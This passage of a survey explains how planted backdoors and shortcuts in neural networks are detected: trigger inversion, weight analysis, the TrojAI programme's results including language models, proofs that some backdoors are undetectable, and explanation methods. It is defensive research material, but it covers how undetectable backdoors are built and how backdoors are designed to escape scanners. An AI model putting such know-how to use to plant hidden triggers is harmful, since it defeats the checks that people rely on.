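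In another check, they generated some 12,000 pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified and tested a second copy of the network, trained from a different random starting point, on them. It misclassified 78%. The failures were therefore not peculiar to one network, but the labels could still be wrong, because both copies would also fail on a picture that lacked the requested object.

The surest way to check generated pictures is for people to look at them. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of classifiers made from image generators, used generated pictures of single objects, including fruit in unnatural colours. The researchers inspected every picture and discarded any that lacked the intended feature. A program then combined the objects into scenes, so that the generator could not make one object larger or more prominent than the other. The generated pictures could still contain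 a pattern linked to the feature that inspection would not reveal.

Invisible differences between generated pictures and photographs seem to matter when the generated pictures are used for training rather than testing. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) names distorted texture, distorted fine detail and a lack of variety as likely reasons why classifiers trained on generated pictures do worse than those trained on photographs.

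Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, report that image generators often produce very similar pictures. This lack of variety is a problem for testing. Wiles and colleagues had already found that ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on generated pictures than on ImageNet's test photographs. On the photographs, it misclassified 16% of the Persian cats, 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish. They suspect that the generator draws unusually typical examples. It can also make rare features too common. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature.

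Testers can get around some of this by naming the feature they want. *DefaultShift* (2026) found that sped-up versions of image generators default to different colours than the originals, and that naming a colour in the request sharply reduces the difference. But generators don't always produce what is requested, especially when it is rare. *FailureAtlas* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that some requests fail because the generator's training data contained few examples, so generators may be least reliable for the pictures testers most need.

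### Cases that nobody has recorded or imagined

Searching a pool for an unusual input works only if the pool contains one. Suppose 0.1% of stop signs have stickers and one sticker in a thousand is a plain yellow square. A pool of a million stop signs would then contain about one with a yellow square. A bandit algorithm might find it by luck, but it couldn't learn from that sign where to look for others.

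People and generators can supply a case that no camera has recorded, but a person or program has to propose it first. For example, an automatic search by Wiles and colleagues attributed the confusion between Persian cats and snow leopards to green backgrounds. When they requested pictures of Persian cats walking in snow, the error was five times as common as with a green background, and ResNet-50 made serious errors on 8.15% of the pictures. The search had missed this, presumably because the generator rarely puts a Persian cat in snow unless the request mentions snow.

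Anyone who knows that the wrong answer is "snow leopard" could think of snow fairly easily. A tester looking for a planted trigger would have no such hint, and the attacker may have chosen a trigger that is hard to guess.

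## Can a planted trigger be recovered from the model itself?

Someone who has the trained network doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the parameters contain whatever links a yellow square to "speed limit". There are two main ways to look for that link. Trigger inversion uses the network to find which small change to an image would produce a given label. Weight analysis looks only at the parameters and compares them with those of other networks, some clean and some backdoored.

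In TrojAI, IARPA's research programme on backdoors, the best detectors usually gave the backdoored model a higher score than the clean one in more than nine out of ten comparisons. But cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can find certain backdoors.

### Searching for the smallest patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues published the original form of trigger inversion, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It relies on a difference between clean and backdoored networks. Someone would have to paint over a large part of each sign to make a clean network read every sign as a speed limit, but a patch the size of the trigger is enough to do this to a backdoored network.

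Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such patch for each label. It describes a patch by a mask m, which says how strongly to cover each pixel (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), and a pattern Δ, which gives the colours. Adding the patch to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. For each label t, the program then solves

minimise Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ · Σ m

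The first sum runs over a set of clean images and is small when the network f gives the patched images the label t. The second adds up the mask values to measure the patch's size, and λ sets how much that size counts. The program solves this problem in much the same way as it would train a network, but it keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the patch.

This yields one patch size s_t per label. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index

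|s_t − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has seven labels and its images are 32 pixels square. The search might give these results.

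| Label | Smallest patch, in pixels | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 9 | 57 | 9.6 |
| Priority road | 58 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Stop | 62 | 4 | 0.7 |
| No entry | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 68 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Yield | 70 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Warning | 74 | 8 | 1.3 |

The median size is 66 pixels and the median absolute deviation is 4. "Speed limit" stands out clearly, with a patch of only nine pixels that could be a three-by-three square. The tester can then put that patch on new sign images and see whether the labels change.

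### Triggers that a simple search misses

The search above assumes that the trigger works on every kind of sign. If it affects only stop signs, no small patch will turn every kind of sign into a speed limit, so the tester has to search each pair of true and target labels separately. With the German benchmark's 43 classes, that means 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43.

K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, treats the choice of which label to search as a bandit problem, like the search for confident errors among groups of images. It works on one label for a few steps, then moves to whichever label looks most promising, based on how small its patch is and how fast the patch is shrinking. According to Reese and colleagues, this cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with methods that search every label in full. Some randomness in the choice also helps, because the attacker's label may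 not look promising early on. In one backdoored model, its patch was still larger than many others in the fifth round of the search.

Triggers are even harder to recover from object detectors, because an image contains many objects and the network considers many possible boxes around them. On the detectors in one TrojAI round, Neural Cleanse and similar methods took 50 hours per model on average, but the time limit was ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It picks the pairs of labels most likely to be involved, then places a patch near an object and tries to change the labels of all the candidate boxes at once. After a few steps it keeps only the boxes whose predictions are shifting towards the target label. ODSCAN also restricts the patch to polygons, because a real-world attacker would most likely use a solid object such as a sticker.

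A trigger can also be a colour filter over the whole image, like those in photo apps, as it was in some TrojAI models. A search for a small patch is badly suited to finding such a filter. Newer methods such as FeatureRE also look for the trigger's effect on the values inside the network, where a filter may leave a compact trace even though it changes every pixel.

### Looking for traces in the parameters

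A backdoor can leave a mark on the parameters that is visible without any images. The last layer of a typical classifier computes the score for label k as

z_k = Σ_j w_kj · a_j

where the a_j are the values from the layer before, which in many networks are never negative. If a yellow square turns every sign into a speed limit, the score for "speed limit" has to come out highest for a much wider range of inputs than the other scores do. A team at the University of California San Diego found that the weights w_kj for the attacker's label therefore tend to add up to an unusually large number. A standard test for a single outlier among the labels can pick this up. The method applies to triggers that work on every class.

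Most weight analysis is less specific. A team collects many networks, about half of them backdoored, and computes summary figures for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest weights. It then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest version skips the summaries and fits

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v·θ + b)))

where θ is the list of the network's parameters, p is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and the second classifier learns v and b.

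The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the numbers in θ without changing the network's answers, so the same position can mean different things in different networks. Sorting the weights within each layer removes this dependence on neuron order but discards the weights' positions. On a set of 250 classifiers for German traffic signs, each trained from its own random starting point, sorting raised the detector's score from 0.44 to 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5.

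Once trained, a detector of this kind can check a network almost instantly. But training it requires a large collection of similar networks, which a buyer with a single sign classifier won't have. The detector also returns only a probability, whereas trigger inversion gives the buyer a patch to test, which is much better evidence in a dispute with the seller.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

Researchers who build a detector can easily tune it to the models they have. TrojAI guarded against this by having NIST, the US standards agency, train the models and keep most of the test material secret. In each round, NIST released some models labelled as clean or backdoored. Research teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on secret test models without internet access. For many rounds, NIST kept a second secret set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set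 through repeated submissions. Over the programme, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

The first rounds used classifiers of artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Many triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. The designers taught the network such a condition by also putting triggers on other signs and keeping the correct labels. A model could have up to four triggers. Later rounds covered object detectors, text classifiers and language models. The teams also got fewer example models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

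The main measure became ROC-AUC, the same AUC used for the X-ray classifiers. Here it measures how well an approach separates backdoored models from clean ones, rather than X-rays with a fracture from those without. The table shows the best results Reese and colleagues list for each approach.

| Models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 | not given |
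| Traffic-sign classifiers, February 2021 | 0.93 | not given |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text, March 2021 | 0.95 | not given |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | not given | 0.97 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | not given |

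ODSCAN scored 0.951 on the object detectors of 2022, just behind a customised version of ODSCAN, and led the 2023 round with 0.926. The two rounds suggest that weight analysis works when the models are otherwise similar. In 2022 all the detectors had one of two designs and were trained on a single data set, so a backdoor was the main difference between them. In 2023 both the designs and the data varied, and one simple form of weight analysis did little better than guessing. Weight analysis also tends to work less well on larger networks, probably because a backdoor can be spread over many small changes to the weights.

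The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models, so it is less secure than it looks.

Even a good ROC-AUC isn't enough to tell whether a particular model is safe, because the reliability of a scanner's alarms also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test where half the models have backdoors, 90% of the models it flags have one. If only one in 1,000 models on the market has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the models it flags there will have one. Nobody knows the real share, but it is presumably far below half.

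### Detectors tuned to one round

NIST took the detectors from three rounds of traffic-sign classifiers and tested each on the models from the other two rounds. Several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, even though the task was the same. One team's detectors, though, became more general from round to round. Another analysis found that many detectors still worked when the network design or source data changed, but were very sensitive to how the models had been trained, for example to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training.

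Some entries also did much better on the released models than on the secret ones. But the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set, since they did not score much better on it than on the further secret set.

TrojAI normally included a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably. But an attacker may accept a less reliable trigger, since a sticker that fools one car in three is still dangerous on a busy road. Such a trigger may also leave a fainter trace in the network. The programme therefore tested its detectors on language models it had originally left out because their triggers worked less often.

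The results differed between two rounds. For models that find the answer to a question in a given text, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC. For the larger language models of 2024, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1.00 on the original test. When the researchers ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a perfect score on the original test didn't guarantee much about weaker backdoors.

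Researchers have also designed some backdoors specifically to escape scanners of these kinds.

### False alarms from clean models

TrojAI had false alarms throughout, partly because a search for small patches also finds the natural triggers in clean networks. If a round white patch with black digits makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the network may be recognising the patch as part of a speed-limit sign. To reduce these false alarms, the programme's designers trained their models to resist small, deliberately misleading changes, which weakens natural triggers.

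Ex-Ray, another method from Purdue, takes a patch that a scanner has found and tries to tell whether it is natural. Suppose the patch makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray first searches a late layer of the network for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying these neurons' values from speed-limit signs to stop signs should make the network answer "speed limit", and copying them the other way should make it answer "stop". These neurons represent the normal difference between the classes.

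Ex-Ray then does the same with plain stop signs and stop signs that carry the patch. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the patch imitates real features of a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural rather than planted. A yellow square should involve different neurons, because real speed-limit signs don't have one. According to Reese and colleagues, adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17 to 41%.

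ODSCAN faces the same problem. A patch can succeed more than half the time on a clean object detector, while the patch that a scanner recovers from a backdoored detector may succeed only 50 to 70% of the time because it is an imperfect copy of the trigger. The success rate alone therefore can't distinguish clean detectors from backdoored ones, so ODSCAN also checks the detector's confidence in each box.

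A natural trigger is a false alarm if the tester only wants to know whether somebody tampered with the network. For a driver, though, a classifier that misreads stop signs with a certain patch is faulty whether or not anyone planted the trigger. A developer who uses Ex-Ray would therefore benefit from keeping the patches it dismisses and checking whether anything like them appears on real signs.

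### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners cannot find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

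Suppose a trainer gives a buyer a two-label classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the other label. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from one an honest trainer would have produced. Undetectability is a stronger property when the buyer can inspect more of the classifier.

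Black-box undetectability applies to a buyer who can submit inputs and see the answers but can't inspect the model. It holds for every training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. It changes its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the original.

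A buyer who looked inside the model might see evidence of tampering, because the construction isn't designed to hide the part that checks signatures. But the buyer still couldn't find any input that triggers that part, so trigger inversion would fail.

White-box undetectability is much stronger. The buyer sees all the parameters and the training data, and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. In one of them, the classifier has the form

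h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and learns only the weights w_i from the data. The dishonest trainer does the same but draws the g_i from a subtly different distribution, built around a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts each g_i·x by roughly a half, plus or minus a whole number. Because cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), this shift flips the sign of every term and therefore of the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite label.

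Distinguishing the two distributions is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the other type of network, which uses a different function in place of the cosine, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

A clean scan therefore can't rule out a backdoor in these networks, no matter how good scanners become. The proof also limits attempts to certify that a classifier resists small changes to its input. Even if a training method always produced such classifiers, a buyer might be unable to tell one from a backdoored copy that mislabels some slightly changed version of every input.

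The theorem is much less relevant to the stop sign with a yellow square, because sign classifiers have many layers and their trainers adjust all of them on the data. The proof also doesn't apply to backdoors planted by poisoning the training images, which Goldwasser and colleagues think probably leave detectable traces. A backdoor that responds only to a valid signature is a serious problem for a bank that fears fraud, but it has practically no chance of being triggered accidentally by something like an ordinary sticker.

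### Extending the proof to deeper networks

Later work has moved closer to the networks that people use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which is about planting backdoors in already trained image classifiers, notes that *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the older proof doesn't carry over because it needs a layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a clear standard for what "clean" looks like, and because it does not address how signals pass through several layers. An intermediate result by Kalavasis and colleagues covers large networks and language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

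The strongest guarantee so far comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoored and honest networks are so close statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The result covers networks of any depth, under three conditions:

- The first layer has fixed random weights and compresses the input.
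- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

An ordinary sign classifier meets the last condition but usually not the first, because training normally adjusts the first layer too.

This backdoor lets the trainer change an input a great deal while the network's output stays almost the same, so a forbidden item might pass as a harmless one. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find such pairs of inputs, again assuming that lattice problems are hard.

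Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the lattice-based construction of 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find small changes that fool the classifier at least as well as changes made with the key. The backdoor is undetectable, but because it gives its owner no special power, it is less alarming as an attack. The buyer's classifier is still no safer.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

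A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. In the white-box construction, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a buyer could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the training ran as agreed. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training. It also works only if the buyer knows exactly which training procedure to ask for, and many buyers hire a trainer because they lack that knowledge.

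Another option is to change how the classifier is used. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which replaces the classifier's answer for an input with the average of its answers for many slightly altered copies. If the copies spread over a distance σ, changes much smaller than σ barely affect the average. The smoothed classifier stays accurate if the correct answers vary smoothly, but its accuracy falls as σ grows. A trainer who knows σ can build a backdoor that needs a larger change, and some triggers, such as a sticker on a stop sign, are already large.

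Another weakness of smoothing, according to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), is that it assumes the classifier is right about most inputs close to the one being classified. A trainer who wants a particular input misclassified can corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs too, and overall accuracy will hardly change.

They propose a method that asks the model about random inputs instead. Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has P calculate

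(x + u) + (y − u)

in three steps. The random number cancels out, so the correct answer is still x + y, but each step now has only about a 15% chance of hitting a faulty input. All three steps are right at least 0.85³ = 61% of the time. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be correct after enough repetitions. At no point does anyone need to know which inputs were faulty.

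Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the true labels nearly follow certain mathematical rules, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree. The methods work however the trainer built the model, as long as it is accurate on average. But they need a rule that connects the correct answer for one input with the correct answers for others, as addition does, and nobody has such a rule for photographs of stop signs.

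## Do explanations of a model's decisions reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

Explanation methods try to show why a trained network gives the answers it does, and a developer can use them without having a particular trigger in mind. They could help find blind spots because a network can give the right answer for a bad reason. If it recognises a stop sign mainly by the pole, an explanation might show this before any car meets a stop sign on a school bus, which has no pole.

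### What a fault would look like

A heat map marks the parts of an image that affected the answer. The simplest kind gives each pixel x_j the brightness

|∂z_k / ∂x_j|

which is how fast the score z_k for label k changes as that pixel changes. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the maps for many slightly noisy copies of the image. With the backdoored sign detector, the map for "speed limit" on a stickered stop sign should be bright on the yellow square. On a plain stop sign there is no square to light up.

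Influence methods look for the training images that most affected a decision. For an input x and a training image x_i, the influence is

I(x, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x_i)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This estimates how the loss on x would change if training gave x_i slightly more weight. For a misread stop sign with a yellow square, the poisoned images should come out near the top of the list, wrong labels included. That would be very strong evidence, but the developer needs the training data and a misread sign to start from.

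Concept scores measure how much a label depends on something a person can name. In TCAV, the best-known method, the tester collects pictures with stickers and pictures without, and finds the direction v in the network's internal values that separates them. The sensitivity of label k to stickers is then

S = ∇z_k · v

where the gradient is now taken with respect to the internal values. A large positive S for "speed limit" would give the backdoor away, but only to someone who thought of testing stickers.

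Image synthesis works without any example of the fault. A program adjusts an image until a label's score, or the activity of one unit inside the network, is as high as possible. This is similar to trigger inversion, but the aim is a picture that a person can recognise. A picture made for "speed limit" might show digits in red circles with a few yellow squares among them.

### Shortcuts planted in X-rays

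*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested the first three kinds of explanation on networks with a known fault. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of one stage, children before puberty, so that the network could learn to identify that stage by the tag. In other versions, they used a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

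To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated

P( f(x with shortcut) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

where j is the label linked to the shortcut. They called a network faulty if adding the shortcut produced that label more than 85% of the time, and sound if no shortcut produced any label more than 10% of the time.

Three measures then compare heat maps, using an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones:

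- Known-shortcut detection compares the faulty network's maps of images containing the shortcut with the correct map, which marks only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the faulty and sound networks on images without the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the faulty network's maps then look normal.
- False alarm compares the two networks on images with the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the sound network's maps then look faulty.

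These are the results on hand X-rays for the simple gradient map and for guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network.

| Measure | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided, tag | Guided, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-shortcut detection | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

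The four heat-map methods tested marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but none could reliably show that a network relied on blur. Guided backpropagation was the best at marking a visible tag, but it also marked tags that the network without the fault did not use.

The value of 0.37 is harder to interpret. By Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, it means only weak similarity, so the faulty network's maps of ordinary X-rays did look different from the sound network's. In principle, that difference could warn a developer, but a developer normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with. The maps of two sound networks might also differ.

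Concept scores also revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, and they produced fewer false alarms than heat maps. But the scores for medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ significantly between faulty and sound networks, so a radiologist who tested only those concepts would not have found the faults.

Influence methods also needed the right input. Tagged images rose to the top of the list of influential training images when the test image had a tag. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines influential training images with heat maps, and its main test also needs the right input. The researchers put a coloured patch on some training pictures of dogs, then added the patch to pictures of ships and looked at why the network called them dogs. Someone who didn't know about the patch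 would have had no reason to put it on a ship.

### Telling people that there may be a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

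| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the model's answers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. The explanations were of some use to people who had not been warned, whose median rating of the faulty model fell from 4 to 3. With heat maps and concept scores, they also rated the sound model higher than the faulty one. But a 3 is neutral, and a company would probably not hold back a product because of it. With influential training images, the rating was 3 in every case, so these images made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

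The researchers concluded that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut if the user already knows what to look for. This still helps a developer who has a specific suspicion.

### A machine that reads the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disagreed with part of this. They argued that the similarity measures are hard to interpret, using made-up heat maps for a simple task to show why. Perfect maps scored 1.000 on known-shortcut detection, but maps of pure noise still scored 0.965.

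They proposed training a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty network or a clean one. In theory, the lowest average loss such a classifier can reach, in bits, is

1 − D_JS

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the explanations from the two kinds of network differ. It is 0 if they look exactly alike, so that the classifier can only guess, and 1 if they never overlap. Because real classifiers did not come close enough to this limit, the researchers used plain accuracy as the score, with 50% for guessing.

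For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The results below are for two collections of computer-drawn images.

| Shortcut | Images | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | flat shapes | 80% | 89% | 72% |
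| Small square | 3D scenes | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| Stripe | flat shapes | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Stripe | 3D scenes | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| Noise | flat shapes | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Noise | 3D scenes | 99% | 70% | 57% |

For the 3D scenes, the faulty networks could be identified from their heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the images lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. But Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would have alerted a person.

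The two studies' findings are compatible because the studies set different tasks. Adebayo and colleagues showed people a model's explanations and asked whether they trusted the model. Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier on explanations from 140 networks, with the right answer for each, and every faulty network had the same shortcut as the faulty ones in the test. Nobody described the shortcut to the classifier, but it had labelled examples to learn from. A developer using this method would need a similar collection of networks, as did the teams that trained weight-analysis detectors for TrojAI. The results don't show whether a classifier trained on square shortcuts would detect a stripe.

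Reese and colleagues report a comparable result for the internal values of language models with planted backdoors. They averaged these values separately over inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that didn't, then used the difference between the averages to tell which new inputs would set it off. The best layer for each backdoor gave an average AUC of 0.935. But this method requires inputs that set off the backdoor, and nobody can collect those without knowing the trigger.

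### Sixteen triggers in one network

A more practical test is to plant many different faults and see whether people can recognise them from the explanations. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object. They planted 12 triggers that they made public and four that they kept secret. Some were patches, such as a smiley face, others were styles that change the texture of the whole picture, and the rest were ordinary objects. A fork in a photograph, for instance, could make the network classify it as "cicada". For each of these objects, the researchers simply relabelled about one in 1,500 training photographs. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

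The first test of heat maps was an easy one. Each of 16 methods was given an image that already contained a patch trigger and had to mark where the trigger was. Most did little better, if at all, than a simple program that marks edges.

The next test covered nine image-synthesis methods. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures it had produced and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people chose correctly no more than half the time with any of the methods. Pictures of what activated individual units inside the network helped less than pictures made for the label, probably because a network represents a trigger by the joint activity of many units.

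*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later public contest on the same network. (SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.) One of the entrants, Yun's team, beat the previous record of 49%. The method with the second-best average was FEUD, from Carnegie Mellon University. It searches for a patch that produces the label, has another model describe the patch in words, and then has an image generator redraw it more clearly. The table shows how often each trigger worked on the network and how many people recognised it from FEUD's pictures.

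| Trigger | Kind | Trigger works | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | patch | 93% | 92% |
| Smiley face | patch | 96% | 82% |
| Green star | patch | 98% | 45% |
| Strawberry | patch | 92% | 17% |
| Jellybeans | style | 96% | 27% |
| Jaguar | style | 98% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | style | 100% | 5% |
| Wood grain | style | 82% | 5% |
| Sandwich | object | 37% | 88% |
| Fork | object | 31% | 85% |
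| Donut | object | 43% | 76% |
| Apple | object | 39% | 3% |

The average over all 12 triggers is about 45%, but hardly any of them are close to it. The average for the four styles is 12.5%, exactly what guessing would give. A trigger's strength had little to do with how easily people recognised it. Elephant skin worked every time, but almost nobody recognised it, while the fork worked less than a third of the time and most people recognised it.

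Some of the pictures were misleading. Only three people in 100 chose the apple, when about 12 would have done so by chance. FEUD described that trigger as "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". For the jaguar style, which makes the network answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, FEUD described a dog standing in the grass. The search seems to have reconstructed the usual appearance of the labelled object instead of the trigger, although FEUD is designed to avoid this.

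Casper and colleagues found the combined results of the contest and the earlier tests encouraging for patch and object triggers, since several methods had helped people find each one. No method worked well for style triggers. FEUD's designers had mainly patches in mind, but most other entrants also did badly on styles. In the X-ray study, too, blur was the shortcut that the explanations missed.

### The four secret triggers

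Entrants could use any means to identify the secret triggers. They knew these were ordinary objects, and apparently also which label each one produced.

| Label produced | Secret trigger | Entrants who found it, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | spoon | 5 |
| Coho salmon | chair | 4 |
| Drum | carrot | 3 |
| Punching bag | potted plant | 3 |

These results are better than the recognition figures would suggest, and the entrants had no list of eight options to choose from. One entrant wrongly answered "barrel" for the drum and "boxing gloves" for the punching bag, which are things one would expect to find near those labels in any ImageNet model.

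Two entrants, Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, found all four triggers. Both compared the backdoored network with a clean one, which helps to remove such normal associations. Clean ImageNet networks are easy to download, but the buyer of a custom sign classifier would have to train one, and might then prefer to use it instead of the purchased classifier.

The contest shows that experts can use explanations to find a trigger nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence that explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects, because every entrant knew there were exactly four triggers to find. Casper and colleagues also note that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, so ordinary faults may be much harder to find.

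### Testing thousands of phrases

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) reduces the need to suspect a particular fault in advance, because it computes concept scores from words alone. The method trains a linear conversion from the vectors of CLIP, or a medical equivalent, to the internal values of the network under test. Any phrase can then be turned into a direction v without collecting pictures. If the internal values come from the layer just before the label scores, the sensitivity of label k's score to the phrase is w_k · v, where w_k holds the weights for that label. Testing another phrase takes almost no extra work.

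One study tested this on a known fault by removing from a large set of chest X-rays every patient with atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) who had no tube, pacemaker or other device, so a network trained on the rest could recognise atelectasis by the device. Its AUC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test images with the same bias but 0.68 on the ordinary test set.

The researchers then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by the network's sensitivity to them. Of the top 50 for atelectasis, 44 mentioned devices and only two related to atelectasis. The highest-ranked sentences included "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately", which refers to breathing and feeding tubes. A developer who had never thought about tubes would almost certainly notice the pattern.

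For a network trained on the full data, 13 of the top 50 sentences mentioned devices. The list alone doesn't show whether this is noise or a milder version of the same shortcut in the original data. The method also depends on somebody having described the feature in writing. Radiologists often write about tubes, but they would have less reason to mention a blurred background.

### Descriptions without the training data

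*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) finds the words automatically. It starts with a phrase such as "a picture of a ___", and a language model fills in the blank. An image generator draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The program then adjusts an input to the language model so that the next word the model chooses produces a higher score. This takes about ten minutes per label and requires neither the training data nor labelled images.

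A method that explains a classifier's decisions in words was tested on two classifiers with well-known shortcuts. The first had learned to tell land birds from water birds using images in which most birds appeared against a matching background. The words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and those for water birds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". None of the eight refers to a bird. For the second, a classifier of blond hair, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", none of which refers to hair. Anyone who read these lists would suspect a problem, even without knowing about either shortcut.

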